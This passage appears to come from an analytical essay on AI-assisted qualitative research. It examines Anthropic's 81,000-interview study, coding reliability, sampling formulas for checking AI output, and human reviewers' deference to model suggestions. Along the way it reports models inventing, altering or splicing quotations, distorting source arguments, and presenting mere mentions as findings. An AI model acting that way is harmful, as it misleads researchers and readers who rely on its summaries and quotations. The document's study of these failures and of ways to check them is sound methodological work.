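Human analysis is also an imperfect standard. The reviewers in the benefits test disagreed on 35% of responses, even though they had started from the same ticked boxes. The psychology students gave a life-story summary the same rating 58% of the time, and they agreed on whether the rating should be positive or negative only 74% of the time.

Human teams can also lose information before they start coding. In large consultations, they often build their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends using 100 to 200 responses. The list can therefore miss a rare view, whereas the tool at least reads every response. Even earlier, interviewers leave details out of their notes, as Lamb and colleagues found.

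Researchers can flatten other researchers' views even without using a model. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-hour workshop in September 2025, where 25 experienced software-engineering researchers discussed using models to find themes. Working in five groups, they noted opportunities, limitations and recommendations. The results section attributes several recommendations to a single group. The discussion turns one group's suggestion into a shared opinion, stating that researchers in general view methods that alternate between model and human as most effective.

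People who know what a summary is for can also prevent flattening. In the Scottish test, one of Consult's themes covered "all protected characteristics", such as age, disability and religion. The officials split it up because they knew they would have to make decisions about each characteristic.

### Two trials and some advice

*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (Pizard, Moreira and colleagues, October 2025) describes two trials in which students used models to combine findings from research papers. The task is similar to synthesizing interviews, and the team had unpublished human syntheses for comparison.

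In the first trial, ChatGPT found relevant but superficial themes in two position papers. In one test, the student told the model to imitate a consensus among several experts, and it seriously distorted some of the papers' arguments. Asking for a panel of experts may therefore not produce a more balanced synthesis.

The second trial tested ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 papers. Their summaries of individual papers were very good. When the models combined the papers' limitations under set categories, the categories they assigned were mostly right, but they left out so many others that their overall agreement with the human synthesis was only just above chance. They also reported points as a paper's results when the paper had only mentioned them.

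Pizard and colleagues list 13 challenges, including sensitivity to small changes in the prompt and doubts about whether the model follows the method named in its output. They report that outputs often seemed useful at first glance but not on closer reading. The models also wrote more than people do, which left more to check.

The researchers at the September workshop had some of the same worries, and one note described models as "notorious liars". Two groups insisted on coding by hand first, because people who skip this step never get to know their data. Others suggested comparing the model's codes with human ones and giving the model a few examples before the full analysis. One group recommended repeating the work with different models, since their biases differ. Ornelas and colleagues add that teams should document their prompts, model versions and checks.

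This advice is sensible, but it is opinion from a half-hour workshop discussion, and nobody there tested it. Coding everything by hand first would also use up much of the time that the models save, so a large study could do it only for a sample, as in Bangladesh. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all leave out the objectors, their agreement will make the summary look more reliable than it is.

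### Quotations

Quotations reassure readers because they seem to come straight from the participants. A model can invent a quotation, change a few words in a real one, or join two remarks from different parts of an interview. None of the tests in this section measured how often models make these errors. Barnard and colleagues consider inventions rare in NotebookLM, which answers from users' files, but they did not count them. In Pizard and colleagues' second trial, the models sometimes left out supporting citations at first, even though the student had asked for them.

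Invented wording in a quotation is fairly easy to catch, because a program can search the transcripts for the exact words. If the quotation is a translation, the search shows only that it matches the English transcript, and someone still has to compare it with what the person said in the original language.

A search also can't show whether a real quotation supports the claim next to it. Ornelas and colleagues include an example from their own research, in which GPT-4 grouped remarks by software engineers into themes. One remark begins with leaders at the front "showing the way" and, after an ellipsis, ends with a leader who "acts in an incorrect way". The published table lists it as evidence for two themes, learning from bad examples and taking inspiration from good ones. It may support both, but a report that printed only the first half would make the engineer sound admiring, even though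 every quoted word would match the transcript.

At Stby, models found relevant quotations quickly, but researchers still had to check that each one had the intended meaning. They could do this properly only when they knew the interviews, and researchers who had done only part of the fieldwork found it harder. The Department for Transport leaves the choice of quotations to the people who write the report. If a model chooses them, it should also supply the interviewer's question and the sentences before and after each one, so that a checker who was not at the interview can see what the interviewee was talking about.

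## Anthropic's 81,000 interviews: classification and quotation at scale

The researchers at Stby could check a quotation properly only when they knew the interview it came from. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a study with too many interviews for any researcher to know more than a fraction of them. Over one week, Claude interviewed Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, draws on 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries and 70 languages. One person reading each transcript in five minutes would need about 6,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, so Claude also sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations.

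### A trial with 1,250 workers

Anthropic (2025) had first tried the system, called Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,000 people in a range of occupations, plus 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work, all recruited through crowdworking platforms. Claude drew up an interview plan from the research goals, and researchers edited it. Claude then interviewed each person in writing for 10 to 15 minutes. Afterwards, a researcher worked with Claude to answer the research questions and find quotations, while a separate AI tool looked for recurring themes and counted how many people mentioned each one.

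The instructions for the planning stage included the researchers' hypotheses about each group, so these can influence the questions asked in every conversation. If a team expects office workers to hide their use of AI, for example, the plan will probably include a question about colleagues' disapproval. In the trial, 69% of the general group mentioned social stigma, but the percentage does not show how many raised the subject unprompted. Readers can check this in the transcripts, which Anthropic published with the participants' consent.

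About 97% of the 1,250 participants felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, and all but 11 would recommend the format. These ratings apply only to the conversation, not to the themes and quotations drawn from it.

The trial also compared participants' accounts of how they use AI with Anthropic's data on actual Claude conversations. In the interviews, 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them with tasks and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In the conversation data, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Participants weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, since the two samples contained different people and some users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends. But even with perfect transcripts and coding, the interviews could only have shown how people describe their work.

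### Three questions and their labels

For the large study, Anthropic used a pop-up to invite Claude users whose accounts were at least two weeks old. Claude asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then gave each person a single label for their main hope.

| Main hope | Share of people |
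|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% |
| Life management | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Another question was "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", and 81% said yes. Anthropic presents the results under the heading "Where AI has delivered on their vision", which is a much stronger claim. Someone who dreams of having her evenings free could truthfully answer yes if AI had once helped her with an email. The NORC experiment also showed that people readily say yes to a chatbot.

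For the question about concerns, people were asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values. Here Claude could assign several labels, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Only about 4% mentioned environmental harm. That figure is probably a poor measure of how many people care about it, because they had just described what they wanted from AI and were then asked about threats to that.

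### What "hand-validated" could mean

People at Anthropic reviewed the quotations before publication to remove details that could identify someone. As for the labels, *Compacting*, an essay in a Substack newsletter, quotes the study's appendix as calling the classifiers "hand-validated". This could mean that a researcher looked through 50 labels and found them sensible, or that several people coded a random sample in a dozen languages without seeing Claude's choices. The study's main text doesn't give the size of the validation sample, a rate of agreement, or any estimate of classification error for its percentages.

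Anthropic has published such figures for other work. In the appendix to a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic reports that human raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation in 84.3% of cases, and on whether it belonged to a category of content creation in 93.9%. If people disagreed with Claude about main hopes as often as they did about types of conversation, the disputed labels would number about

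80,508 × 0.157 ≈ 12,600.

Sorting hopes could be easier or harder than that task, so this gives only a sense of scale.

Agreement could also differ between languages. Claude can read a Korean answer without a separate translation step, but the tests in Mali showed that it handles languages with little written text unevenly. Checking the English interviews would reveal little about the others, and checking even 50 in each of the 70 languages would mean reading 3,500 interviews and finding a competent reader for every language. The main text also doesn't explain how the quotations were translated into English or whether anyone compared them with the originals.

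One quotation, in which a lawyer in India describes overcoming a fear of Shakespeare with AI's help, appears twice. One version includes the remark that "the English felt beyond my abilities", while the other omits it without an ellipsis. The cut is harmless, but it means that at least one published quotation isn't word for word, and readers can't assume that the others are.

Claude was supposed to find "representative" quotations. To judge whether they are typical, a checker would need a random sample of the answers Claude passed over.

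### An answer that fits two categories

A healthcare worker in the United States receives 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses. Now that AI has eased documentation pressure, the worker has more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to family members. Anthropic prints this account under "professional excellence", which covers people who want AI to handle routine tasks so they can concentrate on more valuable work. The label fits if the family members are patients' relatives rather than the worker's own, as they probably are.

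But "life management" includes reducing mental burden, and the worker complains about the "cognitive labor" that went into documentation. A coder who gave more weight to the exhaustion than to the patients could reasonably choose that label. Allowing several labels would have kept both concerns in the statistics, which now include only one. The quotation also describes what AI has already done, so readers can't tell what this person would have used the magic wand for.

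The interviewer's persistence also affects the label. Anthropic reports that many people began with productivity, then talked about family or leisure when Claude asked what it would make possible. An office worker in Colombia first mentioned being more efficient at work, then cooking with their mother. If Claude had stopped one question earlier, "professional excellence" would have been the natural label, but the full answer points to "time freedom". The follow-up is a good question that a human interviewer might well ask, but it also suggests to people that there ought to be something deeper behind a wish to be more productive.

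With so many interviews, chance matters little, but small changes in classification can affect the ranking. Personal transformation and life management differ by about 160 people, so moving 80 people from the larger category to the smaller would produce a tie. The top place also depends on where the team drew the boundaries between categories. If it had combined life management and time freedom, the merged category would lead with 24.6%.

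The boundaries between concerns are also unclear. One American complains that an assistant sounds sure but is often wrong, which imposes a permanent "fact-check tax". This complaint appears under "misinformation", which Anthropic defines with examples such as deepfakes and propaganda. It fits "unreliability" much better, because that definition explicitly includes the burden of verification. Claude may have assigned both labels. But if it often filed such complaints under misinformation, the 13.6% in that category would mix people who fear propaganda with people who are tired of checking their chatbot's work.

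The 26.7% figure for unreliability comes from answers to the question about concerns. Another classifier looked for the subject anywhere in the interview and found it in 37%. Both figures can be right, but the gap between them amounts to about 8,300 people and is more than 30 times the usual margin of sampling error for a sample this large (0.3 percentage points).

A similar problem affects the ratings of people's overall attitude to AI. Claude scored each interview from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more, which counts as positive. A regional chart shows "negative sentiment" averaging 33%. Unless Claude gave almost nobody the middle score of 4, the 33% must include people who were neutral.

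### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic found that hopes and fears often go together. Emotional support from AI came up as a benefit in 16% of interviews, emotional dependence came up as a harm in 12%, and at least one of the two came up in 22%. Both therefore came up in about 16 + 12 − 22 = 6% of interviews, roughly three times the 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 1.9% expected if they were unrelated.

The interview may have produced this pattern by asking participants for a hope and then for something that would go against it. Anthropic replies that the ratio would then be roughly the same for every pair of benefits and harms, whereas it ranges from 1.6 to 3.0. This argument is weakened because some of that variation was bound to occur. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two shares. Half of all participants mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could be at most 2, while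 the ratio for emotional support could reach about 6.

Talkative people could also raise the ratio, since they mention more of everything. But if half the participants were three times as likely as the other half to mention any given subject, the ratio would rise only to 1.25, so a threefold link probably reflects something real about people who rely on AI for comfort.

### The company's customers and the company's product

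According to *Compacting*, Anthropic started with 112,846 interviews and discarded about 32,000 (29%) as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam is sensible, but extremely short answers may come from people who find typing difficult or who don't expect much from AI. Only 1% of the remaining participants had no vision for AI, but the filter might have removed people who answered the magic-wand question with "nothing".

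The interviews cover people who use Claude and were willing to spend a quarter of an hour talking to it about AI. Interviewing more people this way would not make the sample more representative of the general population. Nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic rounds its count for Central Asia to zero thousand, which implies fewer than 500 people. It still reports that learning was the main hope of 14% there, a figure with a margin of error of at least three points either way.

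Anthropic states that the interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using. In later research on Americans' views, it found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Customers would be an especially poor guide to public opinion on that question.

Claude was both the interviewer and the product under discussion. In a transcript that one participant posted online, *Interview with Claude* (2025), it introduces itself as an AI asking about AI and calls this "A bit self-referential!" Some participants addressed it as the Claude they used every day. One South Korean had confided in Claude during a strained friendship and then lost the friend. This participant told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you."

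In their interviews with Claude, 10.8% of participants complained that AI is too agreeable. So people can criticise Claude directly, but nobody knows how many softened their views. To find out, Anthropic could have randomly assigned a few thousand of its users to answer the same main questions on a plain web form.

In the privacy terms, Anthropic told participants that if they had switched on Claude's Memory feature, it might use information from their earlier conversations during the interview. Claude could therefore ask about, for example, a divorce that the participant had not mentioned that day. A checker who had only the transcript would not know where the question came from, and might think the participant had raised the subject.

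### Jobs that people mentioned in passing

In April 2026, Anthropic used the same interviews to study work in *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*. Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and job worries from what they happened to say. People in occupations where Claude already does more of the tasks were more worried about losing their jobs. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks Claude does, the share of people who saw a threat rose by 1.3 points.

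Anthropic concedes that the inferences "could be wrong". As in Bangladesh, errors that are more common for some groups than others could create a false pattern. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI replacing programmers, so if an engineer and a teacher both say "who knows where this will end", a model may interpret the engineer's answer as a worry about their job and the teacher's as a general remark. A team could test for this by having people code equal numbers of engineers' and teachers' answers with the job titles removed.

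The productivity ratings also need careful reading because five of the seven levels on Claude's scale represent gains. A rating of 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 mean increasing gains, so the average of 5.1 is about the middle of the gain levels. Another 42% of people didn't clearly indicate whether AI had made them more productive.

### What an outsider can check

In the trial, readers can open the transcripts, recode them and publish a different count. For the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic offers a Quote Wall, where visitors can browse selected excerpts by region, hope or concern. They can compare a quotation with the definition of its category, as with the fact-check tax, but they can't recount a category, check a translation or see which follow-up question led to a remark.

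Participants don't know how Claude classified what they said. *Interview with Claude* describes an interview that covered the erosion of craft, ADHD and mental load, and whose work gets to matter. If that interview is among the 80,508, Claude classified all of this as one hope. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, another participant writes that the findings "more or less" match their own feelings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because few people would disagree with the findings in question, which are that people want AI to do their boring work and worry that it will take the interesting work.

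Publishing all the interviews could expose participants even with their names removed. If a scientist describes an unusual project, anyone can search for the resulting paper, and an AI model with web access makes the search quick. Outside researchers could instead label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing Claude's labels, and then publish how often the two sets agree.

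In a 2026 pilot using other data, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies of how people use Claude, but gave them only aggregate results. That wouldn't be enough to check the interview classifications, because a checker has to see the transcript and the label together. The terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 are more promising, because Anthropic may share responses with external researchers or journalists, subject to each participant's choices.

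### Can interviewing be delegated?

Some qualitative researchers have an objection that even a flawless check would not address. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, accept that an AI interviewer can collect qualitative data, but deny that this amounts to qualitative inquiry. They see an interview as a way for one person to enter another's reality by drawing on shared experiences. A person who grew up poor may talk more easily about debt with someone from a similar background, and that interviewer may also understand the answer better. Researchers call their relation to the people they study positionality.

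Researchers are also supposed to be reflexive, which means examining how their own background and choices affect the work and telling readers what they find. When Cotter and colleagues interview students, for example, they consider how being professors may influence what the students tell them. They argue that an AI has no life history to examine, but can still reproduce the stereotypes in its training data and the outlook of the company that made it.

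A group of scholars had already rejected generative AI for reflexive analysis, in which the researcher's own perspective is part of the interpretation, in a 2025 statement. If meaning arises between two people, the transcript contains no correct label, and agreement between Claude and a human coder shows only that both sorted the words the same way.

*Compacting* raises a related worry that researchers who don't meet people will not be changed by them. It compares Anthropic's study with the World Bank's Voices of the Poor project in the late 1990s, in which almost 400 people spent about two years gathering and analysing the accounts of some 60,000 participants. One note-taker in Bosnia and Herzegovina wept silently during a discussion group. The team in Uzbekistan called its new sympathy for its own people the study's most important finding.

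A reader commenting on the article by Cotter and colleagues asks what researchers should do when a study needs tens of thousands of interviews in dozens of languages. The question is fair, but the reader assumes that a study would need that many. Forty good interviews by a Kenyan researcher might be more useful than 4,000 short ones for learning why Kenyan teachers distrust chatbots.

The sociologist Corey Abramson (2024) gives a more pragmatic defence of computers in *From Carbon Paper to Code*. He recalls that C. Wright Mills advised sociologists to empty their files onto the floor now and then and regroup the contents, so that familiar categories would stop seeming natural. Software can help with that too. This supports using Claude to rearrange transcripts for a researcher to think about, but gives much less support to having Claude conduct the interviews alone. The debate continues in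 the journals, including in an October 2026 editorial in *Organization Science*, *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI* (Murray, 2026).

Anthropic's reply is that people opened up. *Compacting* quotes the appendix, where the team reports hearing about grief, mental health crises and failed relationships that its human researchers rarely encounter. The team suggests that people find it easy to be vulnerable when no person is listening. That may be true, but the number of interviews could explain much of the impression. If one person in 500 would bring up a recent death in an interview about AI, a researcher who conducts 20 interviews would have a 96% chance of never hearing about one, while 80,508 interviews would include about 160.

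The team was also moved by what it read, which partly answers the worry that interviews at a distance change nobody. But Claude had selected the quotations, and staff most often remarked on how moving it was to see Claude improving people's lives. Even if Claude has no position in the sense that Cotter and colleagues mean, its makers do, and they could examine their position as openly as a professor who interviews students does.

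Evidence could settle several parts of this dispute. Cotter and colleagues claim that an AI interviewer can act only within the parameters its designers set. This seems overstated, since Claude writes follow-ups that nobody specified, and human interviewers work from guides too. They are right that a text interview loses tone of voice, though some voice models may recover part of it. An experiment could show whether people reveal more about debt to an AI or to someone who has been poor.

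No experiment can show whether an interview has to be a meeting between two people. Even if an AI matched expert interviewers on every measure, Cotter and colleagues could consistently hold that nobody had understood the participants. How much that matters depends on what a study claims. To report how many Claude users worry about jobs, Anthropic needs accurate labels and an honest description of its sample, and neither requires a meeting between two people. But Anthropic also concludes that most of the hopes "collapse into an underlying desire" for a better life. This interpretation of what people meant is so broad that almost any answer would fit it, and validating the classifiers would not support it.

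## Human checks compared: what they catch and how much checking is enough

Outside researchers who relabelled a sample of Anthropic's interviews could test Claude's categories, but they would learn little about whether Claude had asked leading questions or whether the translations were right. A check can only find errors that make the AI's output differ from what the checker compares it with.

| Check | What people compare | Errors they can catch | Errors they usually miss |
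|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the summary alone | The summary and their own expectations | Contradictions, implausible claims | Omissions, plausible additions, lost hedging |
| Tracing each claim to the source record | Each sentence and the passage behind it | Additions, changed meaning, wrong attribution | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Coding a sample before seeing the AI's codes | Their own codes and the AI's | False and missed codes, including those that fall mostly on one group | Errors already in the transcript or translation |
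| Bilingual review | The translation and the recording | Mistranslations, a dropped "not", questions softened in translation | Errors in the later coding or summary |
| Participant checks | The record or finding and what the person meant | Misunderstandings, slips that a perfect transcript repeats | Errors that people politely accept |
| Re-contacting a sample of respondents | The record and a second conversation | Invented or mixed-up interviews, topics nobody asked about | Small changes in wording |

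Software can make tracing much quicker. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes MindCoder, which uses a model to group passages into codes and themes. Analysts can inspect each step and follow a theme back to the original text. Twelve people tried both MindCoder and the AI coding in Atlas.ti, a commercial program, and outside experts judged the MindCoder results more trustworthy. However, the experts rated the finished analyses, and an analysis can look trustworthy and still have gaps.

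Following a theme back to its quotations won't reveal a passage that no theme uses, such as the woman's walk to the river in the dry months. To find such omissions, a checker can pick 50 random passages from the transcripts and look for each one in the synthesis. Many will be missing for good reason, but the checker can judge whether any of the missing passages should have been included.

Re-contacting comes from survey research, where supervisors phone some respondents to ask whether the interview took place, how long it lasted and whether the interviewer asked certain questions. An AI interviewer isn't paid per interview and has no obvious reason to make one up, but a respondent may have pasted in answers from ChatGPT, or the speech recogniser may have recorded a "yes" that nobody said. A human caller who repeats two or three of the questions has a fair chance of discovering this, and can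 also ask about anything the first interview missed. The results are hard to interpret, because people change their minds between calls, and those who pick up the phone may differ from those who don't.

Some checks can be combined. A bilingual coder who works from the recordings tests the transcription, translation and coding at once, because a difference between her codes and the AI's may come from any of these steps. She then has to look at each disagreement to find out where it arose.

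### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records contain an error and someone checks *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Records with an error | 50 checked | 150 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only half, a true error rate of 2% is as hard to detect as a rate of 1% would otherwise be, and the chance of finding an error in 150 records falls from 95% to 78%. They would need to check about 300 records to get back to 95%.

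By the same formula, if 3% of all records contain an error, a sample of 100 will have none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding no errors in 100 records is therefore compatible with an error rate near 3%, or near 6% if the reviewers notice only half of the errors. The upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of records checked.

Random re-contacts would probably have exposed the falsifiers in the German refugee survey quickly. Between 6.0% and 7.3% of its interviews were fabricated, so a random sample of 50 would have had a 95% to 98% chance of including at least one fabricated interview. The callers would still have had to reach the respondents and recognise the fabrication.

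When relevant items are rare, a low error rate can also mean missing a large share of them. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers about language models from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. A keyword search selected 152 of 4,077 papers and rejected the other 3,925. To check for misses, one of the researchers read 200 of the rejected papers and found one that belonged in the review. That miss rate of 0.5% would mean about 20 missed papers in all, more than a tenth of the number the search had found. Because the estimate rests on a single miss, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to over 100. The missed paper mentioned GPT-4 just once, so the loss probably did the review no harm. A team that uses an agent to find every interview mentioning a rare complaint should likewise read a sample of the rejected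 interviews and multiply the miss rate by the total number rejected.

Finding errors in a sample doesn't fix the errors in the other records. At an error rate of 2%, 2,000 records contain about 40 errors, and a random sample of 150 contains about three of them. The other 37 or so remain unless the three share a cause that the team can remove, such as a badly worded definition. After changing the definition and running the agent again, the team needs a new sample, because it used the old one to revise the prompt.

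The sample also has to be large enough for each group whose results the report will mention. If 5% of the interviews are in a minority language, a random sample of 150 will include about seven or eight of them. With eight, reviewers would miss a 10% error rate in that language 43% of the time. Checking 29 interviews from that group lowers the figure to about 5%. The extra checks take little work and help guard against systematic error, but reviewers have to plan them before drawing the sample.

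### Correcting the AI's count

With a random sample, a team can also correct a total that the AI got wrong. The corrected estimate is

the AI's average over all records + the average of (human code − AI code) in the sample.

Suppose an AI finds a theme in 30% of 2,000 interviews. People code a random 200 of these without seeing the AI's answers and find the theme in 18%, while the AI finds it in 30% of the same 200. The corrected figure is

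30% + (18% − 30%) = 18%.

In this example the AI adds nothing to the estimate, since the human sample alone also gives 18%. The AI's codes become useful when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. If the sample included more people who raise the theme, the AI might find the theme in 34% of it and the human coders in 22%. The human sample alone would then give 22%, but the corrected figure would still be 30% + (22% − 34%) = 18%.

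The uncertainty in the corrected figure depends on how much the differences between human and AI codes vary between interviews. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × *s* / √*n*. In every case in the table, people find the theme in 36 of the 200 interviews and the AI finds it in 60, but the number of interviews in which both find it varies.

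| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI's codes for all 2,000 | 30% | No sampling error |
| Human codes for 200 | 18% | 12.7% to 23.3% |
| Corrected, if the AI made 24 false codes and missed none | 18% | 13.5% to 22.5% |
| Corrected, if the AI made 40 false codes and missed 16 | 18% | 10.9% to 25.1% |

The first row is dangerous because the AI coded every interview, which makes its figure look perfectly precise even though it is 12 points too high. In the third row, the AI's codes narrow the human interval about as much as 80 more human-coded interviews would. In the last row, the AI errs so often in both directions that its codes only add noise, so the team should ignore them.

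Statisticians have built general methods on this idea. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same correction to averages, regressions and other estimates. Later versions give the AI's codes less weight when they are poor, which largely avoids the problem in the last row. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed the same year, also lets a team sample some records more heavily than others, as long as it knows each record's chance of selection.

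Uneven sampling lets people spend more time on suspicious records. Suppose a program flags 200 of 2,000 transcripts as doubtful. A team checks 100 of the flagged ones and finds 20 with errors, then checks 100 of the other 1,800 and finds one. Each flagged transcript it checked stands for two, and each of the others stands for 18, so the estimated total is

20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58 transcripts, or 2.9%.

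Simply dividing 21 errors by 200 checked transcripts would give 10.5%. The estimate of 58 is uncertain because so much of it comes from one transcript.

These corrections fix the totals, but they don't show which of the other 1,800 interviews have the wrong code, so they don't help someone choosing quotations. A comparison between refugees and hosts also needs a separate correction for each group, because subtracting the same 12 points from both would leave a false gap unchanged.

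The formula also relies on the human codes being right and independent of the AI's. If the coders in the example had seen the AI's answers and removed only half of its 24 false codes, they would have found the theme in 24% of the sample, and the "corrected" figure would also be 24%, one third too high.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

People accept many AI suggestions they would not have made themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, mostly using 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as a line of text that named AI as the source, or already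 highlighted on the form.

| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

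The F1 score and the 19 excerpts come from the version with a plain line of text. GPT-4 had written its labels before the experiment, so its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because the people's labels differed. Unlike the Department for Transport's two tests, this experiment used the same texts throughout, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the rise.

The suggestions changed what a reader would conclude about New Yorkers. They moved reliance on data from the least common personal motive for vaccination decisions to a tie for second place.

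Some of the 15 extra excerpts may be labeled correctly. Someone considering 20 labels for every excerpt can easily forget one, and a suggestion may remind them. No expert decided which labels were correct, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra labels came from helpful reminders and how many from deference to GPT-4. Either way, the human labels were no longer an independent test of GPT-4.

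Agreement among reviewers is equally hard to trust in this setting. The 38% agreement among all five comes from the version with highlighted labels. A researcher who saw only that result might take the higher agreement as a sign of careful coding, even though all five had started from the same answer.

The workers who saw suggestions took longer. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier study by Overney and others in which people coding interviews with AI suggestions also took longer.

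The workers did report understanding the task better, being more confident in their answers, and feeling better able to explain the community's concerns. About 11.6% of answers to hidden test questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers had picked test questions on which nearly everyone agreed, such as those where 13 or 14 of 15 people had chosen the same label. A worker who defers to the AI whenever an excerpt is ambiguous would pass that test.

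Naming AI as the source of the suggestions made little difference. When Llama 3.1 made the suggestions, 65% of its labels were chosen by at least three of five people. People were therefore somewhat more selective, but the model's F1 score still rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Both models are old. A current model would presumably make fewer bad suggestions, but reviewers might then find it even harder to stay alert for the remaining ones. Researchers who know the community have more reason than crowdworkers to resist a suggestion, so they may well defer less, though this experiment didn't test them.

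Deference can also affect the list of codes. Schroeder and colleagues describe another experiment, by Choi and others, in which analysts who had seen a model's list of topics produced different lists from those who had not. A topic missing from the list won't be coded in any interview, so a team should probably draft its own list before asking the model for one.

The simplest remedy is to have people record their own codes before the software shows them the AI's. They can then review the disagreements and change their codes, provided the software keeps their first answers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing alternatives or the model's confidence alongside a suggestion. This might also help, but they did not test it.

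### When checking costs more than it saves

If people take 54 seconds to label an excerpt themselves and at least 66 seconds to review the AI's labels, a team that reviews every label saves no time. This is a fair objection to many plans for human review, especially when the reviewers must be bilingual and the interviews are long.

A study by Prescott and others, cited in Liu and Yu's work on AI interviewing, found a larger contrast. Generative AI finished a thematic analysis in 20 minutes, while people took 567. In the inductive analysis, where the themes come from the data, the AI's themes were 71% consistent with those people found. Checking can take up to 547 minutes before the AI stops saving time, so redoing the whole analysis by hand as a check would take 20 minutes longer than not using the AI at all.

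Checking a random sample avoids this problem if the study is large enough. The sample size needed depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be, and hardly at all on the total number of interviews. Suppose coding an interview by hand takes half an hour.

| Task | 2,000 interviews | 40 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Coding everything by hand | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |
| Two people coding a check sample | 200 hours (200 interviews) | 20 hours (20 interviews) |
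| Error rate that a clean sample still allows | About 1.5% | About 14% |

With 2,000 interviews, the team could spend another 100 hours writing prompts and resolving disagreements and still save 700 hours. With 40 interviews, the check alone takes as long as coding by hand, and it proves much less. Agents are therefore unlikely to save much coding time in a small study if the team checks them properly. They may still be useful in other ways, such as suggesting a second interpretation after the researchers have formed their own.

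A large study can lose part of this advantage if each language has to be checked separately. Checking 150 of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would cover less than 0.2% of them, but checking 150 in each of 70 languages would mean 10,500 interviews, or 13%. Some languages would not have 150 interviews to check.

Human coding needs checking too, which weakens the objection. Careful teams already pay a second person to code part of the material, so only the checking beyond that counts as an extra cost of using AI. How much checking is worthwhile also depends on the consequences of a mistake. A wrong finding could lead to an unnecessary evacuation campaign, which is far more expensive than a few days of a Sinhala speaker's time, but a team that only wants ideas for its next questionnaire can tolerate a rough summary.

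A bigger practical risk is that teams never spend the saved hours on checking. Candello, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Use of GenAI for UX Research in Software Development*, interviewed 21 user researchers, product managers and designers at a large technology company. The user researchers wanted to trace AI findings to the interviews and validate them. The product managers cared more about speed and often overestimated what AI could do, which added to the pressure to finish quickly. A field team could face the same pressure if its funder has read about analyses done in 20 minutes. It helps to budget the checkers' hours before anyone sees the first AI summary, because a convincing summary can make checking seem unnecessary.

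After interviewing eight experienced analysts, Gao and colleagues concluded that software should treat people as interpreters rather than validators. Their tool, MindCoder, therefore has the model compare its own codes with the original text and leaves analysts to decide what the material means. This spares analysts the dull work of checking hundreds of codes, which people do badly when tired. But a model that misreads an ironic remark when it assigns a code may misread it again when it checks the code, and the analyst then starts from a wrong code that has already passed validation.

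### One model supervising another

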